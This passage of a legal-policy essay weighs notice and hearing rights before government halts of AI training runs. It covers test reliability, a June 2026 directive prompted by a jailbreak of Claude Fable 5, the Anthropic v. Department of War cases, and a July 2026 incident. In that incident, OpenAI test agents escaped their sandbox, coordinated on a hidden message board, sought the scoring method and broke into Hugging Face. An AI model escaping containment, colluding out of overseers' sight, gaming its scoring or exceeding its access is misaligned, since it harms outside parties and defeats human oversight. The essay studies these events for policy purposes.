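Incident logs, the files in which computers record what a program did and when, are the closest equivalent to Eldridge's medical file. They mislead mainly because they are incomplete. A log may show that an agent opened a connection to an outside computer but not that an engineer had approved it, or it may attribute an older model's action to a new checkpoint. Two sets of logs are much better than one. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators described a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. In a case like that, the victim has its own records and no reason to protect the developer.

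Capability tests fail in more ways. Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, an official cannot tell whether a score slightly above a danger threshold reflects a real ability or luck. The score also depends on the setup. A tester who gives the model good tools and a hundred attempts will find abilities that a hurried tester misses, and a tester who supplies hints may credit the model with knowledge that came from them.

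A test taken during training can also overstate how dangerous the finished model will be. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a checkpoint from day 50 may readily answer questions that the finished model would refuse. Those answers are a good reason to guard the checkpoint but a weaker reason to stop the run.

The model may also recognize that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means roughly that, shown one transcript of each kind, the model would pick out the test 83 percent of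 the time.

A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but officials can no longer assume that it behaves the same. The usual worry is that a model will act well under observation and officials will miss a hazard. But a model that takes an artificial scenario for a game may also do things that it would not do on a real company's network, and an official who takes the result literally would order a stop by mistake.

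A report from a competitor or business partner may come from excellent engineers who stand to gain or lose from the result. Such reports are more likely to be selective than false. They describe what the model did but leave out whether other models on the market can do the same, which may matter more to an official deciding whether to stop this one. The remedy is to test those other models with the technique used in the report.

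Intelligence, such as a source's claim that a foreign service has copied a checkpoint, is the hardest kind of evidence to correct. The official may not be able to reveal the claim without exposing the source, so the one party that could point out a mistake never hears the claim. Officials may also misunderstand the technology, as the government did in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, and a wrong assumption in a secret file can go uncorrected for a long time.

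### How many stops would be justified

Anyone who designs an alarm has to trade missed hazards against false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this choice for the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor users' requests to a model and block dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A user blocked by mistake can rephrase the question or try another model. An official who sets the alarm for a training run the same way will miss fewer hazards but stop more safe runs, at a cost of up to $4.8 million a day in the running example.

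Suppose officials test 1,000 training runs that have come to their attention for some reason, and 5 percent of them are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 dangerous runs and 95 of the 950 safe ones. If officials stop every run that the test flags, they order 135 stops, of which 40 are justified. That is about 30 percent:

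(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.30

This is because safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe runs produces more alarms than the dangerous runs do. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| For every 1,000 runs tested | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Share of stops justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 95 | 30% |
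| Only 1% of runs are dangerous | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 20% of runs are dangerous | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| The test wrongly flags 2% of safe runs | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Officials stop a run only if a second, independent test agrees | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

The government could truthfully argue that its test wrongly flags only one safe run in ten, even if the developer is also right that seven stops in ten are mistaken. The two rates measure errors against different totals, as did the competing reversal rates in *Mathews*. The opinion favors the developer's measure, because the Court counted errors as a share of all denials of benefits, and the equivalent here is all stops.

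The last row shows the effect of requiring a second positive test, with the same error rates, before ordering a stop. Mistaken stops fall from 95 to fewer than 10, but the number of dangerous runs missed rises from 10 to 18. The drop in mistaken stops assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both laboratories use the same questions, or misread the same quirk of the checkpoint, the second result adds little.

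These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Officials would discover a missed hazard only if something went wrong, and after a halt they might never learn whether the run would have been harmless. The share of dangerous runs is the hardest input to estimate and one of the most influential. Officials can raise that share among the runs they test by testing only those that have already shown some other sign of trouble. An admitted breakout, as in Order A, raises it far more than a rumor does.

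### The June 2026 directive

The federal government has once ordered an AI company, without a hearing, to cut off a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public behind the classifiers described above.

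Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

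Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model, "until further notice". The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a license, but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

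Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

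David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's side in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, thezvi. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He thought it absurd to dismiss a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" as not serious. He wrote that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted the model back on sale once Anthropic had repaired it.

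The two accounts agree that the jailbreak existed but differ on how much it would help an attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations for the order, a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission and a suspicion that the order continued the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. The letter gave no reasons, so none of these explanations could be ruled out from it.

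Talks began within days. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them but reserved the right to change the license requirements (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

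More evidence came out with the restoration. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But weaker models could identify the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

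In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was necessary. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged elsewhere in the department and named the same testing center. His answer leaves open whether anyone there had examined Amazon's finding before June 12. In their August letter, the five senators asked the administration what chance a company has to submit technical evidence and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

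The directive was probably a mistake, at least in its breadth. Officials seem to have been right that the safeguards had a flaw but wrong about the danger it exposed. Had they known that a small, cheap model could produce the same exploit, they would have had little reason to cut off Fable 5 alone, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. This conclusion is uncertain because most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic and no court ever ruled on it. Officials who wanted the flaw fixed regardless of the consequences also got what they wanted. Still, the center's favorable view of the old safeguards, if Anthropic reported it fairly, is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

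The directive stopped access, not training, and a mistake about a training run would be harder to detect. Amazon could test Fable 5 because it was on sale, and Anthropic could respond by trying the same technique on publicly available models. A half-trained checkpoint exists only on the developer's computers. Unless the developer has given outsiders access, only its own staff and perhaps one government laboratory can repeat the test. Officials may not believe the staff, and the laboratory may have produced the disputed result.

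## What notice and a chance to reply would add before the stop

The second Mathews factor covers both the risk of mistaken stops and how much an added procedure would reduce it, so a high rate of mistakes does not by itself entitle a developer to a hearing. That reduction depends on why officials make mistakes. A five-minute phone call might prevent a mistaken stop when the developer knows that the alarming activity was an authorized drill, but asking the developer will not settle whether the finished model would be dangerous if nobody can tell.

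### Seven procedures, from a phone call to a trial

Judge Henry Friendly of the federal appeals court in New York wrote *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975) after *Goldberg* had led many people to demand trial-like hearings from government agencies, and Powell cited the article in *Mathews*. Friendly listed the parts of a fair hearing in rough order of importance, starting with an unbiased decision-maker, then notice of the proposed action and its grounds, then a chance to argue against it. Next came the rights to present evidence, see the other side's evidence and cross-examine witnesses, followed by a lawyer, a transcript and written findings. Friendly thought that a more serious action called for more of these protections, and that a more independent decision-maker reduced the need for the others.

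The table applies this approach to a disputed test result like the one behind Orders B and C, listing procedures from lightest to heaviest. The times are rough estimates because no agency has used these procedures for a halt order.

| Procedure | Time | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call stating the grounds | Under an hour | The wrong company, run or checkpoint | Anything the developer has to look up |
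| Disclosure of the unclassified evidence | A few hours | Misread logs and scores, if the developer can respond | Errors in classified material |
| Written reply | 24 to 48 hours | Missing context, such as an authorized test | False assurances from the developer |
| Technical conference | Half a day | Officials' misunderstandings of the technology | Disputes over a result that both sides understand |
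| Independent evaluator | Several days to two weeks | Lucky scores and faulty test setups | Errors that both laboratories share |
| Judge's approval without the company present | A few hours | Thin evidence and missing legal authority | Anything that only the developer knows |
| Full evidentiary hearing | Months | Witnesses who lie or contradict each other | Dangers that nobody can yet predict |

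Calling the developer first adds almost no burden, since the official has to contact them anyway to stop the run. It also forces the official to settle on a reason, which Lutnick's letter of June 2026 did not contain.

Disclosure of the evidence ranks fifth on Friendly's list, but it deserves a higher place here. A developer that hears only that its model "showed a dangerous ability" can answer only in generalities. If its engineers know which checkpoint the laboratory tested, how many attempts the model had and what tools it used, they can look for the fault themselves. If officials worry that a developer who sees the questions will train the model to pass the test, they can withhold most of the questions and still disclose the method, the scores and a few samples.

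A written reply lets the developer supply facts that officials did not have. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court required a similar chance to reply before a public employer fires someone. A school board had dismissed a security guard, James Loudermill, for saying on his job application that he had no felony conviction. Loudermill said he had believed his conviction was for a misdemeanor. The Court held that the board owed him notice of the charge, an explanation of its evidence and a chance to give his side before it fired him, with a fuller hearing to follow.

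The Court also reasoned that an employee's best chance to influence the decision-maker comes before the dismissal. The same is true of a halt order, because an official can drop a draft quietly but has to admit a mistake in public to reverse an order that has already stopped a famous company's training run.

A developer with $432 million at stake will say in its reply that its run is safe whether or not it is, so officials should give weight mainly to claims they can check, such as a dated authorization for the test or logs from a second computer. A technical conference helps because officials can ask the engineers who ran the system follow-up questions, and because evasive answers are easier to spot in a live conversation than in a letter from a law firm.

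An independent evaluator comes closest to Friendly's unbiased decision-maker. The evaluator can repeat the test without taking either side's word for the result, but a good score on the second test would not show that an engineer had approved the activity that triggered the alarm. Evaluation therefore works best alongside a reply. It also requires access to the checkpoint and takes longer than any other procedure that could realistically precede a halt.

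A judge's approval provides an unbiased decision-maker, but the judge does not hear the developer's side. Approval can be very fast. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case on blood tests for suspected drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned a Kansas county where judges had signed emailed warrants in under 15 minutes. Federal judges can also issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The applicant must show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and its lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. Congress could copy this rule for halts.

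How much a judge's approval is worth after hearing only one side depends on the question. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a judge had let a man attach the home of someone he was suing for assault, based only on the man's short sworn statement. The Supreme Court found this inadequate, in part because a judge cannot work out who started a fight from one side's papers. An undisputed breakout is much easier to judge on paper than a contested evaluation, so a judge's signature would add some assurance to Order A and less to Order B.

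The full evidentiary hearing can wait until after the stop. It is the best way to find out whether a former employee or a manager is lying about a suppressed warning, but it would probably outlast the 90-day run in the example. In the government's view, requiring the hearing first would leave it with no power to halt the run.

### What a reply does to the share of justified stops

The previous section's example produced 135 alarms for every 1,000 runs tested, of which 40 were justified, or about 30 percent. Suppose officials ask each of the 135 developers for a reply, and the replies clear half of the 95 safe runs without persuading officials to release any dangerous ones. Officials then stop 40 dangerous runs and 47.5 safe ones on average:

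40 ÷ (40 + 47.5) ≈ 0.46

About 46 percent of stops are now justified, a large improvement for a two-day procedure, but most stops are still mistakes. The replies would have to clear 58 percent of the false alarms before half of the stops were justified.

The result depends on the replies being more convincing when the run is safe. If officials also released 4 of the 40 dangerous runs, the share of stopped runs that are dangerous would fall to 43 percent. If persuasive lawyers got half of the dangerous runs released along with half of the safe ones, the share would return to 30 percent, and the only effect would be fewer stops of both safe and dangerous runs. This is a good reason for officials to ask for evidence rather than reassurance.

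Nobody knows whether half is realistic. *Mathews* is weak evidence that it is, since most of the reversals there came at reconsideration, but the agency had months to reconsider, not 48 hours. A reply would probably remove more errors in cases like Order B, where the developer ran the system and has its own records, than in cases that rest on intelligence from abroad.

### Notice in national security cases

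The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has repeatedly considered whether national security excuses the government from giving notice. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the State Department had designated two organizations together as one foreign terrorist group. The court held that the department had to tell them what it planned to do, show them the unclassified evidence and let them answer at least in writing before the designation, unless it showed a particularized need to postpone these steps.

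The same court extended the rule to business in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Barack Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court required notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though the order came from the president. Obama had acted under the Defense Production Act, one of the older laws that officials might invoke to halt AI training.

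Judge Garcia applied these cases on August 18, 2026, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. In January 2024, the Defense Department had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors used in self-driving cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies." Listed companies cannot receive certain federal contracts, grants and loans. That October, the department withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai on a revised record, without first showing it the evidence or letting it reply.

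The government argued that a company with advance notice might create new firms and hide its ownership. The court did not rule this out in general, but it wanted an explanation of why notice to Hesai would have that effect. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it knew that the department was watching it. The court contrasted this with a 1974 forfeiture case, in which the owner of a yacht could have moved, hidden or destroyed it with advance warning.

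A similar argument will come up with halts, because a developer who learns of a coming order could copy the checkpoint to a computer abroad. Under *Hesai*, officials would have to explain why they expected this developer to do that. A company that has discussed a disputed test result with officials for a week already knows they are worried, so formal notice would give it little new reason to hide anything.

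The Defense Department also argued that its error was harmless because Hesai had not said what new evidence it would have submitted. The court refused to excuse the error, since Hesai never had a chance to answer the record before the decision became final and the judges could not presume that an answer would have made no difference. The ruling helps a developer, who would otherwise have to prove that an official would have changed his mind.

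But the court left Hesai on the list when it sent the case back for the missing process. It had taken the same approach in *NCRI*. A developer could therefore win its due process claim and still have to keep its chips idle while officials read its reply.

### Anthropic's case in California

The closest case to a halt order so far arose from an earlier dispute with Anthropic, the same company involved in the June directive. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that military contractors could not do business with the company. A formal letter calling Anthropic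 a supply-chain risk arrived on March 4.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the Mathews test in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, decided on August 27, 2026. For the private interest, she found a liberty interest and did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest. The damage to its reputation counted because officials had both called Anthropic a danger to national security and barred it from competing for federal work. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

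A halted developer could make a parallel argument, because Orders B and C would publicly mark its model as dangerous and take away the developer's legal freedom to train it. That argument gives the developer a second basis for a due process claim if a judge doubts that it has a property interest in finishing a training run.

On the risk of error, Lin found that officials had misunderstood how the technology works. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The model does not change on its own, and the department must test any new version before anyone uses it. The government eventually stopped defending the claim about remote interference.

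In a sworn statement on March 17, Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's access. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic had been filing its engineers' explanations since March 9. The timing suggests that a technical conference in February would have exposed the problem, though it does not prove that the explanations changed Michael's mind.

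Lin acknowledged that Anthropic knew the government objected to its contract terms. But Anthropic had no chance to contest the factual grounds for the designation, which it learned only after it sued. A developer facing a halt is in the same position if it knows officials worry about its models in general but does not know about the test result behind the order.

Finally, Lin found no urgency that could justify skipping notice. The department controlled when it installed any future version of Claude, so it could hold off during a few days of discussion. Officials had also given themselves up to 180 days to remove the models they already had. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael was still telling its chief executive by email that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled for Anthropic on due process and also found that officials had retaliated against it for its public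 statements.

She also pointed out in her opinion that the department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Friendly would have put that defect at the top of his list. A halt statute could avoid it by keeping the official who orders the stop apart from anyone who buys the developer's products or negotiates with it.

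### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can review that exclusion. The court upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but an agency head can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, provided they follow as soon as practicable. The majority held that due process was satisfied because the department had promptly explained its reasons and then let Anthropic contest them.

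The department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court thought any failure to give earlier notice was harmless because Anthropic had made its arguments afterward and lost. The majority also doubted that the misunderstanding mattered. Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and the court said the department could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

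Different judges of the same court had decided *Hesai* only five weeks earlier. The two decisions can be reconciled, because Anthropic eventually got to answer the evidence and Hesai had not done so before its listing became final. The 2018 law also provides for urgent cases, whereas the law behind Hesai's listing did not mention notice at all. But the September approach is troubling, because if a later reply can always cure a missing earlier one, officials lose very little by skipping notice. They also receive the reply after they have committed themselves, as Hegseth had on February 27 when he wrote, "This decision is final."

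Anthropic made a version of this argument before the ruling. *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company called the June decision cursory and contradictory. By then the department was saying that its decision had not depended on whether Anthropic could reach installed models. This is the strongest evidence against the value of a reply, since the company corrected the facts and the decision stayed the same. The same result would also be expected if the real reason was the contract dispute. A reply can prevent a mistaken stop only if the official would act differently on different facts.

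The Washington ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the judges would probably grant the request. If they do, the due process claim may not be the reason. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of "supply chain risk", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

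The California ruling is not secure either. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier, temporary order from March was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, developers can cite Lin's decision and *Hesai*, and the government can cite the September ruling, which binds the lower federal courts in Washington unless the full court sets it aside.

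### Why a blacklisting differs from a dangerous run

These cases all concerned labels, contracts or ownership. The government was mostly protecting itself as a customer, which it could do during the notice period by not buying or installing anything. Halting a training run protects people outside the government from something the developer controls. While officials wait 48 hours for a reply, the model keeps training, and under facts like Order A its agents may still be active on other people's computers.

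Notice could cause harm in some halts. The developer might rush to copy a checkpoint, and a model with access to the company's email might read the warning. An official who relied on either danger would need evidence about that company or model to satisfy *Hesai*. The risk that a model would read the warning is also a reason to choose carefully how to give notice, for example by calling one named executive instead of writing to the whole legal department.

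However, a halt order usually depends on narrower questions than a blacklisting does. Michael's memo was based on whether the government could trust Anthropic, which no log or test can settle. A developer's records can often show whether an agent had permission to open a connection, or whether a score came from a faulty setup. If a halt order is based on facts like these, a reply beforehand should catch more mistakes than it did in the Pentagon dispute.

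The two kinds of case also differ in how judges weigh the loss. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion during the lawsuit, it weighed "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer under Order B would also claim mostly financial harm, and the government would describe the danger on its side as at least as grave. But the government would lack the argument from an active war unless the model had some military role.

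For Order A, a reply could hardly change the decision to stop, because the developer admits the breakout. But an hour's call might narrow a company-wide shutdown, since the engineers may know which computers the agents reached and whether cutting a particular connection would contain them. A full two-day reply would help most with Order B, which depends entirely on a test result that the developer disputes.

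### Evidence the developer may not see

Some halts will rest on intelligence that officials cannot reveal. The government can keep classified evidence secret, but it must generally still give notice. Garcia restated the position from *NCRI* that national security may allow measures to protect classified information but does not by itself justify postponing the whole process. The developer is still entitled to the unclassified part of the evidence.

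Courts have suggested ways to help people respond to secret evidence. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in California reviewed the freezing of an Oregon charity's assets over alleged links to terrorism. The court accepted that the Treasury could rely on secret evidence, but held that it should have considered providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. It found these errors harmless, so they did not change the outcome for the charity.

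Relying on cleared lawyers is of limited use in an emergency, since getting a clearance takes far longer than 48 hours. Some developers already have cleared staff. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to Lin's opinion. A startup that has never worked for the government would have nobody who could read the file. A cleared lawyer may also miss a technical mistake in it, so at least one cleared engineer would be more useful.

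Officials can also test a secret claim without disclosing it. If a source reports that a foreign intelligence service copied a checkpoint on a certain night, officials could ask the developer for its access logs for the whole month. The developer would not learn which night mattered, and the logs might show that the file never left the building. If the test questions are classified, for example because they concern nuclear weapons, officials could still disclose the score, the number of attempts and the tools the model had.

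If nothing can be disclosed, a judge could read the secret file alone and check whether the unclassified summary is fair. This review would catch exaggeration more reliably than technical errors. It might also catch needless secrecy. In the California case, the government invoked its power to limit disclosure and then filed its entire record on the public docket.

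## The government's interest in not waiting

Under the third Mathews factor, courts count the harm that could occur while officials hear the developer before a halt, which takes from an hour to two weeks, plus the administrative burden of the hearing. This interest is narrower than the government's interest in preventing a catastrophe, which would outweigh anything a company could lose.

### What the government gains by acting first

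The narrower definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Hawaii police found about 89 pounds of marijuana at James Good's home in January 1985, and he pleaded guilty to a drug offense. Four and a half years later, without Good present, federal prosecutors persuaded a magistrate judge that the law allowed them to take the house. The government seized it without warning him and collected his tenants' rent of $900 a month.

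The Court held five to four that Good should have had notice and a hearing first. Justice Anthony Kennedy set aside the government's broader interest in confiscating drug property and weighed only "the specific interest in seizing real property before the forfeiture hearing". That interest was slight because a house cannot disappear, unlike the yacht that the Court had allowed the government to seize without notice in 1974.

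Kennedy also required the government to show that milder measures would not work. A notice in the land records could prevent a sale, a restraining order could prevent destruction of the property, and ordinary warrants could deal with new crimes. Good had already admitted his offense, but that made no difference, because the government can have a strong case and still be able to wait. Likewise, an official who is right that a model is dangerous still has to explain why the developer could not have two days to reply.

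Under Order B, officials fear what the finished model could do, but on day 50 it is still 40 days from being finished. The third factor therefore covers mainly what could happen on days 51 and 52. AI Futures Project suggests that the government might eventually limit each company to about a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential disaster, such as human extinction. At that limit, if the risk were spread evenly, two days would account for about 0.07 percent, or one chance in 1,500.

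The government's interest remains large under the narrow definition, because one chance in 1,500 of human extinction would still be a terrible risk. But officials have to support their estimate for those particular days, and the risk is rarely spread evenly over time. It is much higher while agents are loose on other people's computers than while a model is only processing text.

The government's claim is strongest when harm could occur before anyone can remove its cause. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to stop a coal mine immediately, without a hearing, if a violation put the public in immediate danger. The law defined immediate danger as a condition likely to cause serious physical harm before the operator could correct it, and it required officials to answer a request for relief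 within five days.

The administrative cost of hearing a developer before a halt is tiny. If ten specialists each spent 16 hours on a reply, at $150 an hour, the bill would be $24,000, about what the example run costs every seven minutes. In *Mathews*, by contrast, the extra hearings would have been numerous and expensive. A shortage of qualified people is more likely to be the constraint, especially if several incidents happen at once.

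### When a model in training can act

In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection and takes no actions. The risk of direct harm rises in a later phase called reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Models sometimes learn to earn it in ways their developers did not intend, such as cheating on a test, a behavior engineers call reward hacking (Fortune, 2026). Developers often give the model a command line and other tools in this phase, so a training run can affect computers beyond its own cluster.

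An official who claims an emergency should therefore know whether the model, or any checkpoint engineers were testing, was using tools on day 50, and what those tools could access.

A delay of hours matters when agents are active outside the developer's network, because they work around the clock, in large numbers, and can pass what they find to one another. If that activity ended last week and engineers have closed the route the agents used, officials have time to write to the developer before ordering a halt.

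### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on timing comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model, under weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet.

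Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The investigators, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

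The table combines the two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents | 60 days before |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 46 days before |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage | 6 days before |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board | 3 days before |
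| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins | |
| July 12 | The attack winds down as many agents' runs end | 1 day after |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 days after |

An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. An official with the May evidence could have heard the company's side at length in the six weeks that followed.

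By July 10, the situation had changed. An official who learned of the agents' plans that day and allowed 48 hours for a reply would have received it after the break-in had spread across several of Hugging Face's systems. This is the strongest evidence that a government may sometimes need to act without waiting even two days.

But no official could have used that power in time, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20. Skipping notice saves time only after somebody has discovered the danger. OpenAI also began stopping the tests on July 19, the day of the alert, so a government order would have added little.

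The agents first showed the behavior during training, but the attack came from tests. An order that stopped only training would have left those tests running, so Order A would have to cover the agents' other work too, or it could miss the danger that justified it.

### Theft, misuse and hidden copies

A training run can also produce a model that others misuse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states, and says developers should also guard against insider threats.

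Copying a checkpoint can be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. A checkpoint that also holds the training algorithm's internal state would be several times larger and might take a couple of hours. Officials who know that a thief is inside the network may therefore have no time to ask for a written reply, though they probably have weeks to get one if an audit finds only that security is weak.

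Stopping the training run would not prevent the theft in either case, because the thief could copy an existing checkpoint. An order to disconnect the checkpoint from outside networks would be much more useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unintended route to several Anthropic models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. The company needed to close the route but did not need to halt its training.

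Misuse inside the company raises a similar problem. An employee might plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen using a checkpoint that has not yet learned to refuse such requests. Hours would matter if officials knew of a particular person with a plan, but if they were only concerned that too many employees had access, they could wait for the company's reply. The existing checkpoint would remain usable during a halt in training, so the order would also need to restrict access to it.

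The last danger is that a developer given notice will hide a copy of its checkpoint. This could also happen within hours, since a checkpoint is easier to move than a yacht. Moving the training run itself is much harder, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is as immovable as Good's house.

Officials could therefore order the developer to preserve its checkpoints and make no new copies immediately, then allow 48 hours for a reply before stopping the run. The first order would barely burden the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve model weights and other records after certain incidents and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

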